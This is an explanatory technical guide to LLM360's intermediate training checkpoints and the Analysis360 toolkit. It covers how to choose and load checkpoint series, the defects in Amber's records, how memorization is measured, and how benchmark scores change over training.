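# LLM360's intermediate training checkpoints and the Analysis360 toolkit

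## Choosing a series of checkpoints and checking its records

LLM360 is a project that publishes large language models with their training records. Petuum, an AI company, and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi launched it in December 2023 with researchers at several American universities. For each model, the project aims to release checkpoints (copies saved throughout training), the training text in its original order, the logs and the code. Its Analysis360 repository contains tools for studying the checkpoints.

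A language model uses a very large set of numbers, its weights, to predict the next token in a text. A token is usually a word or part of a word. During pretraining, the long first stage of training, an algorithm runs the model over an enormous text collection, measures its error in predicting each next token (the loss), and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals, mainly so that they can restart training after a fault. A checkpoint from partway through the run is an intermediate checkpoint. LLM360 divides its training data into consecutive portions, called data chunks, and saves a checkpoint after each.

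AdamW, the algorithm used to train Amber and Crystal (LLM360's first two models), keeps running averages of recent adjustments for every weight, called the optimizer state, and uses them to set the next adjustment. Restarting from the weights alone resets these averages, so the next stretch of training departs from the original run.

If a finished model can complete a quotation or add two numbers, its weights don't show whether it gained that ability in the first tenth of training or the last, or whether it lost the ability for a while in between. A researcher can run the same test on each checkpoint in a series and narrow the change down to the interval between two of them. The matching data chunk shows which text the model trained on in that interval, but this is only a correlation. To test whether the text caused the change, the researcher has to return to the earlier checkpoint and train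 again on different text, and the optimizer state matters for that.

### The release standard and its predecessor

In *LLM360*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023) say that a developer should publish four things: the pretraining data, with its processing code and order; the training code and all settings; every intermediate checkpoint, with optimizer states where the algorithm keeps them; and the logs, including loss and benchmark scores. The "360" stands for openness from all angles and for the 360 points in training at which many of the releases have data. In the joint launch announcement, Cerebras, the chip company that supplied the computer for Crystal, promised "up to 360" checkpoints, which describes the later releases more accurately.

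MBZUAI opened the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) in May 2025, and IFM now presents LLM360 as part of its work. On Hugging Face, which hosts the files, LLM360 keeps its old address only so that existing links work, and it asks people to use the IFM name in new code.

The closest predecessor was Pythia, a family of models that EleutherAI released in February 2023. It offered 154 checkpoints per model, at sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, along with the training data and its order. Liu and colleagues credit it as the precedent but argue that it no longer reflects current practice, since its models trained on 0.3 trillion tokens in a single stage. Amber trained on four times as much text but came in only one size, so Pythia remained the better design for comparing small models with large ones until K2-Horizon appeared in 2026.

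| Release | Paper | Parameters | Training tokens | Checkpoints | Order of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amber | Dec 2023 | 6.7B | 1.26T | 360 | One shuffled mix in 360 chunks |
| Crystal (first named CrystalCoder) | Dec 2023 | 6.7B | 1.4T | 143 | Three stages with a rising share of code |
| K2 Diamond | Jan 2025 | 65B | 1.4T | 380 saved, 140 uploaded | Two stages, in chunks |
| K2-V2 | Dec 2025 | 70B | 12.25T in pretraining | No total on the model card | Pretraining, then four mid-training stages |
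| K2-Horizon | Nov 2026 | Six models, 0.9B to 375B | 5T (0.9B), 15.1T (375B), 22T (the other four) | 380 across the six | Pretraining, mid-training and post-training |

Some of these counts need checking before they are used in a study. For Crystal, *CRYSTAL* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives 136 checkpoints in the abstract and 152 in the introduction, while the 2023 paper gives 143 and the model card has no total. For K2 Diamond, *LLM360 K2* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 120 of the 360 first-stage checkpoints and 20 from the second stage had been uploaded, because each exceeds 100 GB. The paper describes the uploads as evenly spaced, but the model card for LLM360's *K2* lists checkpoints 351 to 360 consecutively and gives no newer total. Listing the repository's branches shows which checkpoints are available, since each has its own branch.

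### Matching a series to a question

Amber is well suited to studying how a model changes during training. LLM360 pooled all its sources, shuffled them once and cut the result into 360 equal chunks, so every chunk has roughly the same mix of web pages, code, books and papers. A change between two checkpoints is therefore unlikely to come from a change in subject matter. Each chunk holds about 3.5 billion tokens, which is about 760 weight updates at Amber's batch size. This spacing gives a detailed record of most of the run but not of the start, where only two checkpoints fall within the first 2,000 updates, while LLM360 was still raising the learning rate (the size of each update) to its peak. The rate then falls tenfold by the end of training, so late changes may reflect smaller updates as well as more text.

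Crystal is the series for asking what a change of data does. The card for IFM's *CrystalCoder* sets out the stages:

- Stage 1 covers 345 billion tokens, half of SlimPajama, a cleaned collection of mostly natural-language text.
- Stage 2 takes the other half and adds two passes through StarCoder, a collection of program code, for 927 billion tokens in all.
- Stage 3 adds 100 billion tokens of Python and web code, with 10 billion more from SlimPajama.

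Tao and colleagues put the share of code at about 5% in the first stage and 63% in the second.

The effect of the new data is much easier to isolate at the first boundary than at the second. Tao and colleagues reset the learning rate at both. Between stages 1 and 2 it barely changed, from 0.0087 to 0.0088, so a shift in ability there most likely comes from the data. Between stages 2 and 3 it rose about fifteenfold, from 0.00014 to 0.002. Over stage 3, Crystal's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell from 74.4 to 72.0, while its score on the programming test HumanEval rose from 23.9 to 28.4. We can't tell from the checkpoints alone how much of either change came from the new code and how much from the higher learning rate. Comparing the loss across a boundary doesn't help either, because code is easier to predict token by token than prose.

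K2 Diamond has ten times Amber's parameters and was trained on a similar amount of text. LLM360 used a different data mix for K2 Diamond and deliberately repeated parts of it, including Wikipedia six times over, so researchers can't attribute a difference between the two models to size alone. The project also kept extra checkpoints from two loss spikes, which are sudden rises in the loss during training.

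The K2 Team's *K2-V2* paper (2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter model trained on nearly nine times as much text as K2 Diamond. Pretraining used mostly natural text, and four stages of mid-training then introduced specialised data, longer documents and examples of reasoning. To find when a reasoning habit appears, a researcher can compare the checkpoints from before and after each stage.

K2-Horizon is the only one of the five with a controlled design for comparing model sizes. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* paper (2026) reports that the 3.7B, 7B, 32B and 36B-A4B models share one 22-trillion-token corpus and one recipe, and that two pairs of models trained on identical batches. The 36B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, which stores 36 billion parameters but uses only about 4 billion for each token, so users can also compare that design with ordinary dense models. The team held the learning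 rate constant to the end of pretraining for every model except the 0.9B, so these models avoid the complication of Amber's falling rate.

The drawback is that the checkpoints are far apart. None of the four has more than 70 checkpoints, and some of those belong to later stages, so the average gap over 22 trillion tokens of pretraining is at least 310 billion tokens, about ninety times Amber's.

### Loading a checkpoint and planning storage

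Hugging Face calls a named version of a repository a revision. To load an Amber checkpoint with the Transformers software library, a researcher passes its tag as the revision:

```python
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

repo, tag = "IFM/Amber", "ckpt_100"
tok = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(repo, revision=tag)
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(repo, revision=tag)
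```

The other series work the same way, but their tags are named differently. Crystal's tags give the phase and step, as in `CrystalCoder_phase1_checkpoint_055500`, and K2-V2's give the stage, as in `base_0720000` or `mid_4_final`. Crystal also needs the setting `trust_remote_code=True`, which allows code from the repository to run on the researcher's machine.

It is easy to leave out the revision, and the checkpoint that then loads by default differs by series. Amber's model card lists the default as `ckpt_359`, the last checkpoint. Crystal's default is the end of the third stage. K2-V2's is the end of the fourth mid-training stage, so a study of plain pretraining that relied on K2-V2's default would test the wrong model. Branches can also change after their first upload. LLM360 later edited the configuration file of Amber's `ckpt_357`, for example, so it is safer to record the exact commit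 as well as the tag.

In the discussion thread *Inquiry on Open-Sourcing Model Checkpoints*, a member of the LLM360 team confirmed that Amber's checkpoints are equally spaced in tokens and that each data file corresponds to one checkpoint. The file names match, so `train_100.jsonl` goes with `ckpt_100`. Numbering starts at zero, so `ckpt_100` comes after 101 chunks of data, or about 353 billion tokens. Because LLM360 saved a checkpoint after each chunk, the series appears to contain no copy of the untrained model.

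A user who opened the thread *Stage 2 Dataset Table Looks Incorrect, Copied from K2-Chat* found that K2 Diamond's data files stop at 359 while its first-stage checkpoints run to 360, which suggests that the labels are offset by one and checkpoint 360 follows file 359. The user also found no data files for the second stage, checkpoints 361 to 380. Unless those files have since been added, users can match text to checkpoints only in the first stage.

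Storage is often the deciding factor in choosing a series. The table below assumes that every checkpoint in a series is as large as the one whose size is known.

| Series | One checkpoint | Ten checkpoints | Full public series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amber | 27 GB | 270 GB | up to 9.7 TB |
| Crystal | 13.2 GB | 132 GB | 1.9 TB for 143 |
| K2 Diamond | over 100 GB | over 1 TB | over 14 TB for 140 |
| K2-V2 | 290 GB | 2.9 TB | total unknown |
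| K2-Horizon 7B | 18 GB | 180 GB | 1.3 TB for 70 |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 758 GB | 7.6 TB | 52 TB for 68 |

Few studies need every checkpoint. Ten evenly spaced Amber checkpoints are about 36 chunks apart. If an ability appears once and stays, a researcher can find the two checkpoints it appears between, then repeatedly halve the interval by testing a checkpoint near the middle. This takes about six more downloads to narrow the change to a single chunk, for a total of about 16 checkpoints and around 430 GB. Abilities that come and go require more closely spaced checkpoints.

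Some questions can be answered without the weights. In LLM360's *Amber* repository, the folder for `ckpt_349` includes small files, about 16 kB together, with its results on four benchmarks. These are convenient for a first look, but a few are worth rerunning because published scores can differ. For the final Amber model, LLM360's card gives a score of 43.67 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, whereas Liu and colleagues report 34.00.

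### Defects in Amber's records

The European Open Source AI Index, an outside inventory of how open AI models are, lists Amber's data as well documented and openly available and counts 360 released checkpoints. This shows that the files exist, but not that they form an unbroken record. Liu and colleagues report several faults in the run.

In four of the 360 chunks, the loss computation returned "not a number" instead of a value. The team skipped those chunks, intending to return to them, but found that they tended to cause the same failure wherever they came in training. About 14 billion tokens, or 1.1% of the data mix, therefore never contributed to the model as planned. This hardly affects average scores, but it matters for any study that sorts text into "seen" and "unseen", such as a measurement of memorization, because researchers would mistake text from a skipped chunk for text the model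 saw and forgot. Liu and colleagues do not give the four chunks' numbers in their account of the fault.

To complete the planned schedule, the team then trained on the first four chunks again, so the whole run covered 356 distinct chunks. The last four checkpoints, `ckpt_356` to `ckpt_359`, include this repeated training. This confuses comparisons between early and recent text in the final model, because the model saw the first four chunks both at the start and at the end of training. The simplest remedy is to end a study of forgetting at `ckpt_355`.

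The skips also make it less certain that file numbers match checkpoint numbers. If LLM360 numbered the public files in the order of training, the last four should duplicate the first four. If it numbered them before training began, the file and checkpoint numbers move one further apart after every skipped chunk. Comparing `train_000.jsonl` with `train_356.jsonl` is an easy way to check.

The missing optimizer states limit experiments more. LLM360's training software saved only the weights, so every restart reset AdamW's running averages, which Liu and colleagues suspect caused the undefined losses. Nobody can now resume Amber exactly as it was. This weakens one of the uses they propose for the series, which is to start from an intermediate checkpoint and change the data mix. A researcher can still do this with a control, by restarting twice from the same weights, once with the original data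 and once with the new, and comparing the two branches with each other instead of with the published run. This control doesn't help in studying what caused the original failures, because the optimizer states that preceded them were not saved.

Liu and colleagues contradict their own account of the fault. Their table comparing open models lists Amber's optimizer states as released, and their conclusion includes optimizer states among the released artifacts. The account of the fault is more credible, because the folder for `ckpt_349` holds weights, settings, tokenizer files and benchmark results, but no optimizer file.

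The last defect is that the software saved the weights at reduced precision in the first part of the run. They were 32-bit numbers during training, but the software saved them in BF16, a 16-bit format that covers about the same range with far fewer significant digits. Liu and colleagues corrected this later and think it may have reduced accuracy somewhat. The effect on benchmark scores is probably slight, but the problem is serious for a study of how far the weights move from one checkpoint to the next, because rounding hides small movements and the switch to full precision looks like a sudden change in the model.

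The same problem occurs at the end of the series. The late checkpoints `ckpt_349` and `ckpt_357` of *Amber* take about 27 GB each, or four bytes per weight, while the default version takes 13.5 GB, or two bytes per weight. File size is a quick but incomplete test, since software can store a rounded number in a 32-bit slot. In that case the lower 16 bits of every weight are zero. Converting all checkpoints to BF16 before comparing them gives them the same precision, but loses some detail in those that had full 32-bit precision.

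### What IFM promised and delivered for K2-Horizon

At first, it was unclear whether K2-Horizon's records were public. IFM launched the six models on 3 September 2026 as a fully open family. In *K2 Horizon*, a report for the German site KIberblick, Cornelißen (2026) checked this claim against the files a day later. The weights were available under a standard open licence, but the two training datasets linked from the model cards returned an authorisation error, and neither was among IFM's public datasets.

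IFM's model cards were also inconsistent. On the card for *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF*, a compressed version of the 7B model, IFM described the intermediate checkpoints, data and code as already public. On the cards for the 375B flagship and *K2-Horizon-MoVA-36B-A4B*, it wrote that they "will be released". Cornelißen thought IFM had announced the release before delivering it, not that it had been deceptive, and advised anyone who wanted the models for reproducible work to check first.

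By November, the K2-Horizon paper listed 380 checkpoints with links, logs from 58 training runs, 17 code repositories and 21.6 TB of pretraining data. The data is now in five datasets under new names, which IFM's *Pretrain-Behaviors* page also lists. The web text dataset, *TxT360 v2*, displays actual documents with their sources and dates. At one point, however, the page for IFM's *SFT-Reasoning* had a full description but no data files, so it is worth opening each dataset before planning work that depends on it.

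A researcher who wants to trace a checkpoint back to its text still faces two problems. First, Amber's files follow the checkpoints, but IFM arranges the five datasets by subject, such as mathematics, code or planning, so the researcher would first have to reconstruct the order of training from the code and settings. Second, the K2 Team released the pipelines that produced the mid-training and post-training data and states that others can regenerate it, but where a pipeline uses a language model to write text, a second run will generally produce different text. K2-V2 is the better choice for mid-training work that depends on the exact documents, because LLM360's *K2-V2* card links to the mid-training dataset itself, TxT360-Midas.

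## Running Analysis360 and measuring memorization

Analysis360 is LLM360's collection of code for tests that a researcher can run on each checkpoint in a chosen series. On its home page, LLM360 calls the contents "open reference implementations", which means working examples for others to copy and adapt. Some parts are close to ready for use, while others are little more than instructions.

### What the repository contains

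| Part | What it provides | Models in its instructions | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Settings and results for 17 tests, and code to measure prediction error | Amber, Crystal | Usable |
| Toxicity and bias | One bias test among the 17 | One of the two | Mostly missing |
| Memorization | A script and a demo notebook | Amber | Usable |
| Unlearning | Training code and a demo notebook | LLM360 models in general | Needs a restricted dataset |
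| Interpretability | Instructions for adapting another library | Amber | Work in progress |

The benchmark folder follows the settings of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. In the March 2025 version, LLM360 has results for both Amber and Crystal on nine of the 17 tests. The table also gives the number of worked examples ("shots") in each prompt, since more examples usually raise the score. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, Amber's results use five examples. Crystal has one set of results with no examples and another with five, so only the five-example set is comparable with Amber's.

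The safety tests cover less than LLM360's descriptions suggest. The folder's introduction mentions toxicity and bias, but the table has no toxicity test, and its only bias test is CrowS-Pairs. In the 2023 paper, Liu and colleagues also mention BOLD, another bias test, which isn't in the table either. The K2 Diamond paper by Liu and colleagues also includes knowledge of dangerous topics in the repository's scope. Anyone who wants to track toxicity through training will probably need to supply their own test.

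LLM360's *Unlearning* folder has code for training a model to lose hazardous knowledge. The training text comes from WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, and users must request access to its biology collection separately. LLM360 overstates the safety of unlearned models when it describes them as "inherently safe, as they lack the knowledge to be misused". A model can stop giving hazardous answers and still keep knowledge that further training brings back.

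The interpretability analysis, which studies a model's internal workings, takes the most effort to set up. LLM360's *Mechanistic Interpretability* folder relies on a separate library, TransformerLens. The user downloads that library, adds `LLM360/Amber` to its list of models in `loading_from_pretrained.py`, and pastes a block of loading code at line 1730. That line number will be wrong in other versions of the library, so it is better to look for the function `get_pretrained_state_dict`, where the block belongs.

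The block also builds each checkpoint's tag from a plain number, while Amber's tags always have three digits. If the user asks for checkpoint 50, the code requests `ckpt_50`, but the tag is `ckpt_050`. Changing one line of the block fixes this:

```python
revision=f"ckpt_{int(cfg.checkpoint_value):03d}",
```

### Whether it covers the newer models

None of these instructions mention K2-V2 or K2-Horizon. The memorization folder still covered only Amber in April 2026, four months after the K2-V2 paper appeared. According to the *K2-V2* paper, the K2 Team used a different code collection, Eval360, for the model's benchmarks. The *K2-V2* model card links to evaluation code but doesn't mention Analysis360. IFM's card for the 36-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model doesn't mention it either.

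LLM360 may have extended the repository after K2-Horizon's launch in September 2026. Running `git log -1` in a fresh copy shows the date of the last change.

A researcher could adapt the memorization code to a newer model such as K2-V2, since the checkpoints load in much the same way, but would need more GPU memory. LLM360's demo runs on a single A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory, which is ample for Amber's 13.5 GB of 16-bit weights. K2-V2's 70 billion parameters take about 140 GB at the same precision, so the model needs at least two of these GPUs.

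### Setting up the memorization test

A language model memorizes part of its training text when it can reproduce the text instead of only predicting something similar. This can expose private information, and it can also make a model look more capable than it is if the text includes test answers. LLM360's *Memorization* folder contains the code for measuring it in Amber. Installation takes a few commands:

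```bash
git clone https://github.com/LLM360/Analysis360.git
cd Analysis360/analysis/memorization
pip install -r requirements.txt
pip install flash-attn --no-build-isolation
```

The main script, `single_ckpt_memorization_eval.py`, tests one checkpoint at a time. It reads training text from files such as `data/train_100.jsonl` and saves a separate result for each pair of checkpoint and chunk. This makes it easy to test a checkpoint on chunks from later in training, which is the most important control in the study.

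LLM360's instructions and code still use the project's old Hugging Face name, so anyone who plans to maintain the scripts should replace `LLM360/Amber` with `IFM/Amber` throughout.

### How the memorization score works

Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 sequences from each of Amber's 360 chunks and used the first 64 tokens of each. They gave the model the first 32 tokens as a prompt, had it generate the next 32, and compared the result with the original text. The memorization score is the share of tokens that match:

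score(k, l) = (1/l) × the number of positions at which the generated token equals the original

Here k is the length of the prompt and l is the length of the continuation, both 32 tokens in this study. If 24 of the 32 generated tokens match, the score is 24/32, or 0.75. If all 32 match, the score is 1 and the sequence is 32-extractable.

The comparison is strictly by position, so one extra token can ruin the score of a near-perfect copy. In this shortened example, each word stands for a token:

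| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | to | be | or | not | to | be | that | is |
| Generated | to | be | or | maybe | not | to | be | that |
| Match | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no |

The generated text contains seven of the eight original words in the right order, but it scores only 3/8, or 0.375. In a 32-token continuation, an extra token at the very start could reduce the score to zero even if the model then copied the first 31 original tokens.

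Other researchers have proposed measures that capture more of these partial copies. *Extending Memorization Dynamics in Pythia Models from Instance-Level Insights* (2025) uses n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive tokens. Comparing n-grams instead of tokens at fixed positions can count copied text that has shifted position.

Another problem is that these tests usually take the model's most probable token at every step. Chen and Shokri (2026) point out that the correct token may be among the model's top five choices but rank just below a more common one. They compare this to a person who gets an identity number slightly wrong on the first try. An exact-match test counts such a sequence as not memorized, although someone who could try several guesses might still recover it. The share of 32-extractable sequences is therefore a conservative measure of what an attacker could extract from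 a model.

### What the study found in Amber

Liu and colleagues found that more than 1% of the sequences were 32-extractable. If each sequence fills Amber's 2,048-token window, the model trained on about 600 million of them, so 1% is roughly six million.

Liu and colleagues compared ten checkpoints, testing each on the chunks it had already trained on, and found that the extractable share grew as training went on. Scores also clustered at exactly 1, the maximum, which copied passages of 40 and 400 tokens would both receive. They conclude that Amber can memorize passages much longer than 32 tokens.

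Each checkpoint had the highest memorization scores on the text it had seen most recently. The score for a given chunk of text then fell a little as training continued, but later rose again and kept rising. The same sequences tended to score high at different checkpoints, so the model wasn't memorizing a new random selection each time.

### How precise the figures are

If the true rate of extractable sequences is 1%, a sample of 1,000 should contain about ten, but the number will vary by chance. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation in the measured rate. It is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true rate and n is the number of sequences in the sample. About 95% of samples give a rate within two standard errors of the true rate.

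| Sample | Sequences | Standard error at a 1% rate | Range for 95% of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chunk | 1,000 | 0.31 percentage points | 0.4% to 1.6% |
| 36 chunks | 36,000 | 0.05 percentage points | 0.9% to 1.1% |
| All 360 chunks | 360,000 | 0.02 percentage points | 0.97% to 1.03% |

The overall figure is therefore precise, but the figure for a single chunk is not, so a difference between 0.8% in one chunk and 1.3% in the next could easily be chance. Liu and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by grouping chunks, with an average of 36 per group if their ten checkpoints are evenly spaced.

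A researcher can measure change more precisely by testing the same sequences at both checkpoints. Suppose 10 of 1,000 sequences are extractable at one checkpoint and 13 at a later one, because four became extractable and one stopped being so. The net change is three sequences, with a standard error of about 2.2. With a separate sample at each checkpoint, the standard error would be about 4.8.

Larger samples are also practical. Each chunk contains about 1.7 million sequences, and sampling 10,000 of them reduces the standard error for one chunk to 0.1 percentage points. Because LLM360 shuffled the text, the first 10,000 lines of a file should serve as a random sample.

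### Separating memorization from predictable text

A larger sample doesn't show whether the model memorized a sequence or could have completed it anyway. A model can easily continue numbered lists, standard legal notices and routine program code correctly without having seen that particular copy. It also gets better at this as it trains, so the extractable share could grow even if memorization didn't.

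Chunks that the model hasn't reached yet serve as a control. At `ckpt_100`, for example, a researcher can test chunks from just before and just after that point. The shuffle gives both sets the same mix of sources, and the same model completes them. If 1.2% of recent sequences were extractable and 0.5% of upcoming ones were, training on the recent chunks would account for the difference of about 0.7 percentage points.

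Liu and colleagues include unseen chunks in one chart, but they don't say how much of the 1% would remain after subtracting the rate for unseen text. The 1% figure is good evidence of how much training text Amber can reproduce, but weaker evidence of how much it learned from seeing a specific passage.

The comparison also works for individual sequences. If the model fails to complete a sequence at the checkpoint before training on its chunk but reproduces it exactly at the checkpoint after, it probably memorized the sequence from that chunk. If it succeeds at both checkpoints, either the text was predictable or the model had already trained on another copy. Predictable text could also explain why the same sequences score high at many checkpoints.

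Duplicates are harder to deal with. LLM360 combined Amber's sources without further filtering, and two of them, RefinedWeb and C4, come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Together they supply 69% of Amber's tokens. The same page may therefore appear in several chunks, and the model may have already trained on a sequence from an "unseen" chunk. Subtracting the unseen rate then removes some genuine memorization along with the predictable text. To avoid this, a researcher can search the earlier chunks for each sampled passage and separately analyse the passages that have no earlier copy.

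The repeated training on Amber's first four chunks can also mislead, because their scores may rise sharply in the last four checkpoints, as if the model had regained memorization it had lost. The effect on the average of a large group of chunks is modest. If the extractable rate in four of 36 chunks doubled from 1% to 2%, the group's average would rise from 1% to only 1.11%. Even so, a study of early memorization that uses the last four checkpoints should leave those chunks out.

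The final model was trained on every chunk in the collection except the four that LLM360 skipped. Those four could serve as a control if someone identified them, but they're not ideal, because whatever caused their errors may also make their text unusual.

### How later research bears on the findings

The dip and recovery in a chunk's score have at least three possible explanations: the model improves at predicting text in general, later chunks contain duplicates of the text, or the model regains access to information it had stored all along. Comparing each chunk's score with the score on unseen text tests for general improvement, and removing duplicates tests for repeated exposure.

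Independent research also found that memorized text can return after a model seems to have lost it. Researchers followed individual sequences through training, and most kept the same status, memorized or not, long after the model had last seen them. Some memorized sequences disappeared from the model's output and later reappeared without the model training on them again. A failed test at one checkpoint is therefore poor evidence that a model has permanently lost a passage. For a privacy check, it makes sense to test several neighbouring checkpoints and count a passage as memorized if any of them reproduces it.

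*Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training* also finds a strong bias towards recent data in OLMo-2 13B, an open model with about twice Amber's parameters. It finds that models memorize text more when it occurs more often, too. The study measures memorization both by the probability the model gives to a sequence and by whether a prompt can extract it. Amber's score measures only extraction, so it misses passages that have become much more probable without becoming the model's first choice.

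In *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, Potts (2026) describes a test by Kuditipudi, Huang, Zhu and colleagues for whether one model derives from another. They check whether the order in which the first model was trained on its text correlates with the probabilities that the second model assigns to the same text. The test works without the full training order, and even after the second model has been fine-tuned or merged with others.

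The same principle could help show whether Amber's file numbers match its checkpoint numbers. At `ckpt_200`, the most recent chunk should score highest, with lower scores for the chunks after it. If the peak is at `train_202.jsonl` instead of `train_200.jsonl`, LLM360 had probably skipped two chunks by then. Average probabilities would work better than exact matches because every sequence contributes to the average, but only about one in 100 is extractable.

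None of these checks gives complete control over what the model saw. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues address this by training models in pairs. One model in each pair trains on an ordinary English collection, and the other trains in the same way but with selected passages added, including book extracts, biographies and test questions. If only the second model can complete an added passage, the insertion is the likely cause. If both can, the passage was predictable or already in the collection. Hubble is better for measuring the effect of adding a passage, while Amber can show how memorization develops in text that nobody deliberately added, at 360 points in one training run.

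## Tracking abilities and loss spikes through training

Researchers can also use a series of checkpoints to see when a model learns to answer questions, write code or do arithmetic. They run the same benchmark on each checkpoint and plot the score against the amount of training text. The training loss is a finer record that shows where the run went wrong.

### Running one benchmark over many checkpoints

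Tests of different checkpoints should use the same questions, worked examples, numerical precision and scoring rule, because changing any of these can move a score by more than the training did. Tao and colleagues found that Crystal, at the end of its second training stage, scored 42.46 on MMLU with no worked examples in the prompt and 48.42 with five.

The loop below tests eleven Amber checkpoints with lm-evaluation-harness, the free evaluation program that LLM360 later used for K2 Diamond:

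```bash
for n in 000 036 072 108 144 180 216 252 288 324 355; do
  lm_eval --model hf \
    --model_args pretrained=IFM/Amber,revision=ckpt_$n,dtype=bfloat16 \
    --tasks hellaswag --num_fewshot 10 --batch_size 8 \
    --log_samples --output_path results/ckpt_$n
done
```

The `dtype` setting gives every checkpoint the same precision, and `--log_samples` saves the answer to each question.

The plot needs a line at chance level, the score from random guessing. This is 25% on a test with four options, such as MMLU or HellaSwag, and close to zero on tests that require writing a program or working out a number. Scores on four-option tests are easier to interpret after correcting for guessing. If a model can answer some questions and picks at random on the rest, the share it can answer is (score − 25)/75.

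Scores at neighbouring checkpoints also differ by chance. As with memorization, the most precise comparison uses the same questions at both checkpoints and counts the answers that changed. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, has 1,319 test questions. Suppose 80 go from wrong to right between two checkpoints and 60 go from right to wrong. The net gain is 20 questions, or 1.5 percentage points. The standard error is about √(80 + 60), or 12 questions, so the gain is less than two standard errors and could be chance. Even a clear difference may be a temporary fluctuation in training, and comparing several checkpoints helps show whether it lasts.

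### Amber: two rising curves, one falling and one near chance

In the 2023 paper, Liu and colleagues ran four benchmarks on all 360 of Amber's checkpoints.

| Test | What it measures | Course during training | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Common sense | Rose throughout | 74.14 |
| ARC | School science | Rose throughout | 41.89 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | Drifted down | 34.00 |
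| MMLU | Knowledge in 57 subjects | Fell, then rose | 30.76 |

Amber's MMLU score is statistically above chance, since the test has about 14,000 questions and the standard error is only 0.4 points. But a model that answered about 8% of the questions correctly and guessed the rest would get about the same score. So the early fall in the score probably doesn't mean Amber lost knowledge. A model with almost no relevant knowledge may choose one answer letter more often for a while and then another, which can move its score slightly.

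The TruthfulQA score more likely fell because of something the model learned. The questions tend to elicit popular misconceptions, and a model that gets better at predicting web text may also get better at repeating them. Crystal's score also fell, from 38.96 after its first stage to 35.91 after its third.

The rounding of Amber's early weights and the optimizer resets make small bends in these curves hard to interpret, but neither is likely to explain a rise that continued through the whole run.

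### Crystal: what happened when the data changed

Tao and colleagues report Crystal's scores at the end of each stage. The scores improved substantially in the second stage, when the share of code rose from about 5% to 63%, but the results in the third were mixed.

| Test | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 71.62 | 74.38 | 71.97 |
| ARC (harder set) | 42.83 | 47.44 | 47.01 |
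| MMLU | 25.72 | 48.42 | 48.78 |
| GSM8K | 2.12 | 12.36 | 10.39 |
| HumanEval (Python) | 7.44 | 23.90 | 28.38 |
| MBPP (Python) | 8.92 | 30.99 | 36.37 |

Only the intermediate checkpoints show that Crystal's HellaSwag score fell from about 71 to 67 in the first 1,000 steps of stage 2. The score took about 70% of the stage, or some 650 billion tokens, to recover. Most other benchmarks dropped at the same point. Stage 2's peak learning rate was almost the same as the rate at the end of stage 1, so the sudden change of data is the best explanation. Tao and colleagues suggest that a more gradual change might have avoided the drop.

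The gains over the rest of stage 2 are harder to explain. MMLU rose from chance level to 48.42, and Tao and colleagues suggest that code may have helped with this test of general knowledge. But the learning rate also fell about 64-fold during the stage, from 0.0088 to 0.00014, after falling only from 0.012 to 0.0087 in stage 1. Scores usually improve as the learning rate falls, because smaller updates let a model's weights settle. Crystal was also trained on another 340 billion or so tokens of ordinary text in stage 2, about as much as in all of stage 1. Tao and colleagues propose repeating the stage without the code, which would test their idea directly.

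The learning rate and the data both changed at the start of stage 3, so the later scores cannot be attributed to either change alone. Crystal's Java score rose from 22.79 to 27.21, although the new data contained no Java, and its Bash score fell from 10.76 to 6.96. These changes amount to seven and six problems out of 158, so chance may explain much of them. The two-branch control suggested for Amber would separate the two causes if both branches started from the last stage 2 checkpoint and used the same learning-rate schedule.

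The benefit of stage 3 also depended on later fine-tuning. After Tao and colleagues fine-tuned both versions to follow instructions, the one without stage 3 scored 34.12 on HumanEval and the one with it scored 33.29. They concluded that the extra stage had not been worthwhile.

### K2 Diamond: early, late and vanishing abilities

K2 Diamond's MMLU score rose sharply early in training. In the K2 Diamond paper, Liu and colleagues contrast this with Amber and suggest that larger models are better at memorizing facts. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Crystal has no more parameters than Amber and still reached 48 on MMLU.

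Other scores were too unstable to show a trend. K2 Diamond's final MBPP score was ten points below its highest score during training. On the programming tests, the team sampled tokens partly at random, so the same checkpoint could score differently on a second run. A developer who chose the checkpoint with the highest MBPP score would therefore be selecting partly for luck.

The paper's longitudinal study breaks the averages down by individual question at 120 of the first-stage checkpoints, or about one in three. The token counts below assume about 3.9 billion tokens per checkpoint.

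| Task | First correct at checkpoint | Consistently correct from | Tokens by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indent Python code properly | 3 (earliest tested) | 3 | 12 billion |
| Work out pay for two weeks at $10 an hour | 21 | 21 | 82 billion |
| Write code for the perimeter of a pentagon | 42 | 99 | 385 billion |
| Write a loop that picks items from a list | 42 | 162 | 630 billion |
| Write code for the area of any regular polygon | 11 | Never | – |

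The gap between the first correct answer and consistent success is the most useful part of this record. Someone with only a few checkpoints could conclude that the model learned the loop at checkpoint 42 or at 162, depending on which checkpoints they had. The polygon answer was right at checkpoint 351 and wrong again at 360.

On GSM8K as a whole, K2 Diamond improved almost linearly, but single questions behaved very differently. Liu and colleagues divided the 120 checkpoints into six groups of 20 and counted the correct answers in each:

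| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dozens of eggs eaten in 60 days | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 16 | 20 |
| Birds left in a backyard | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 10 | 20 |
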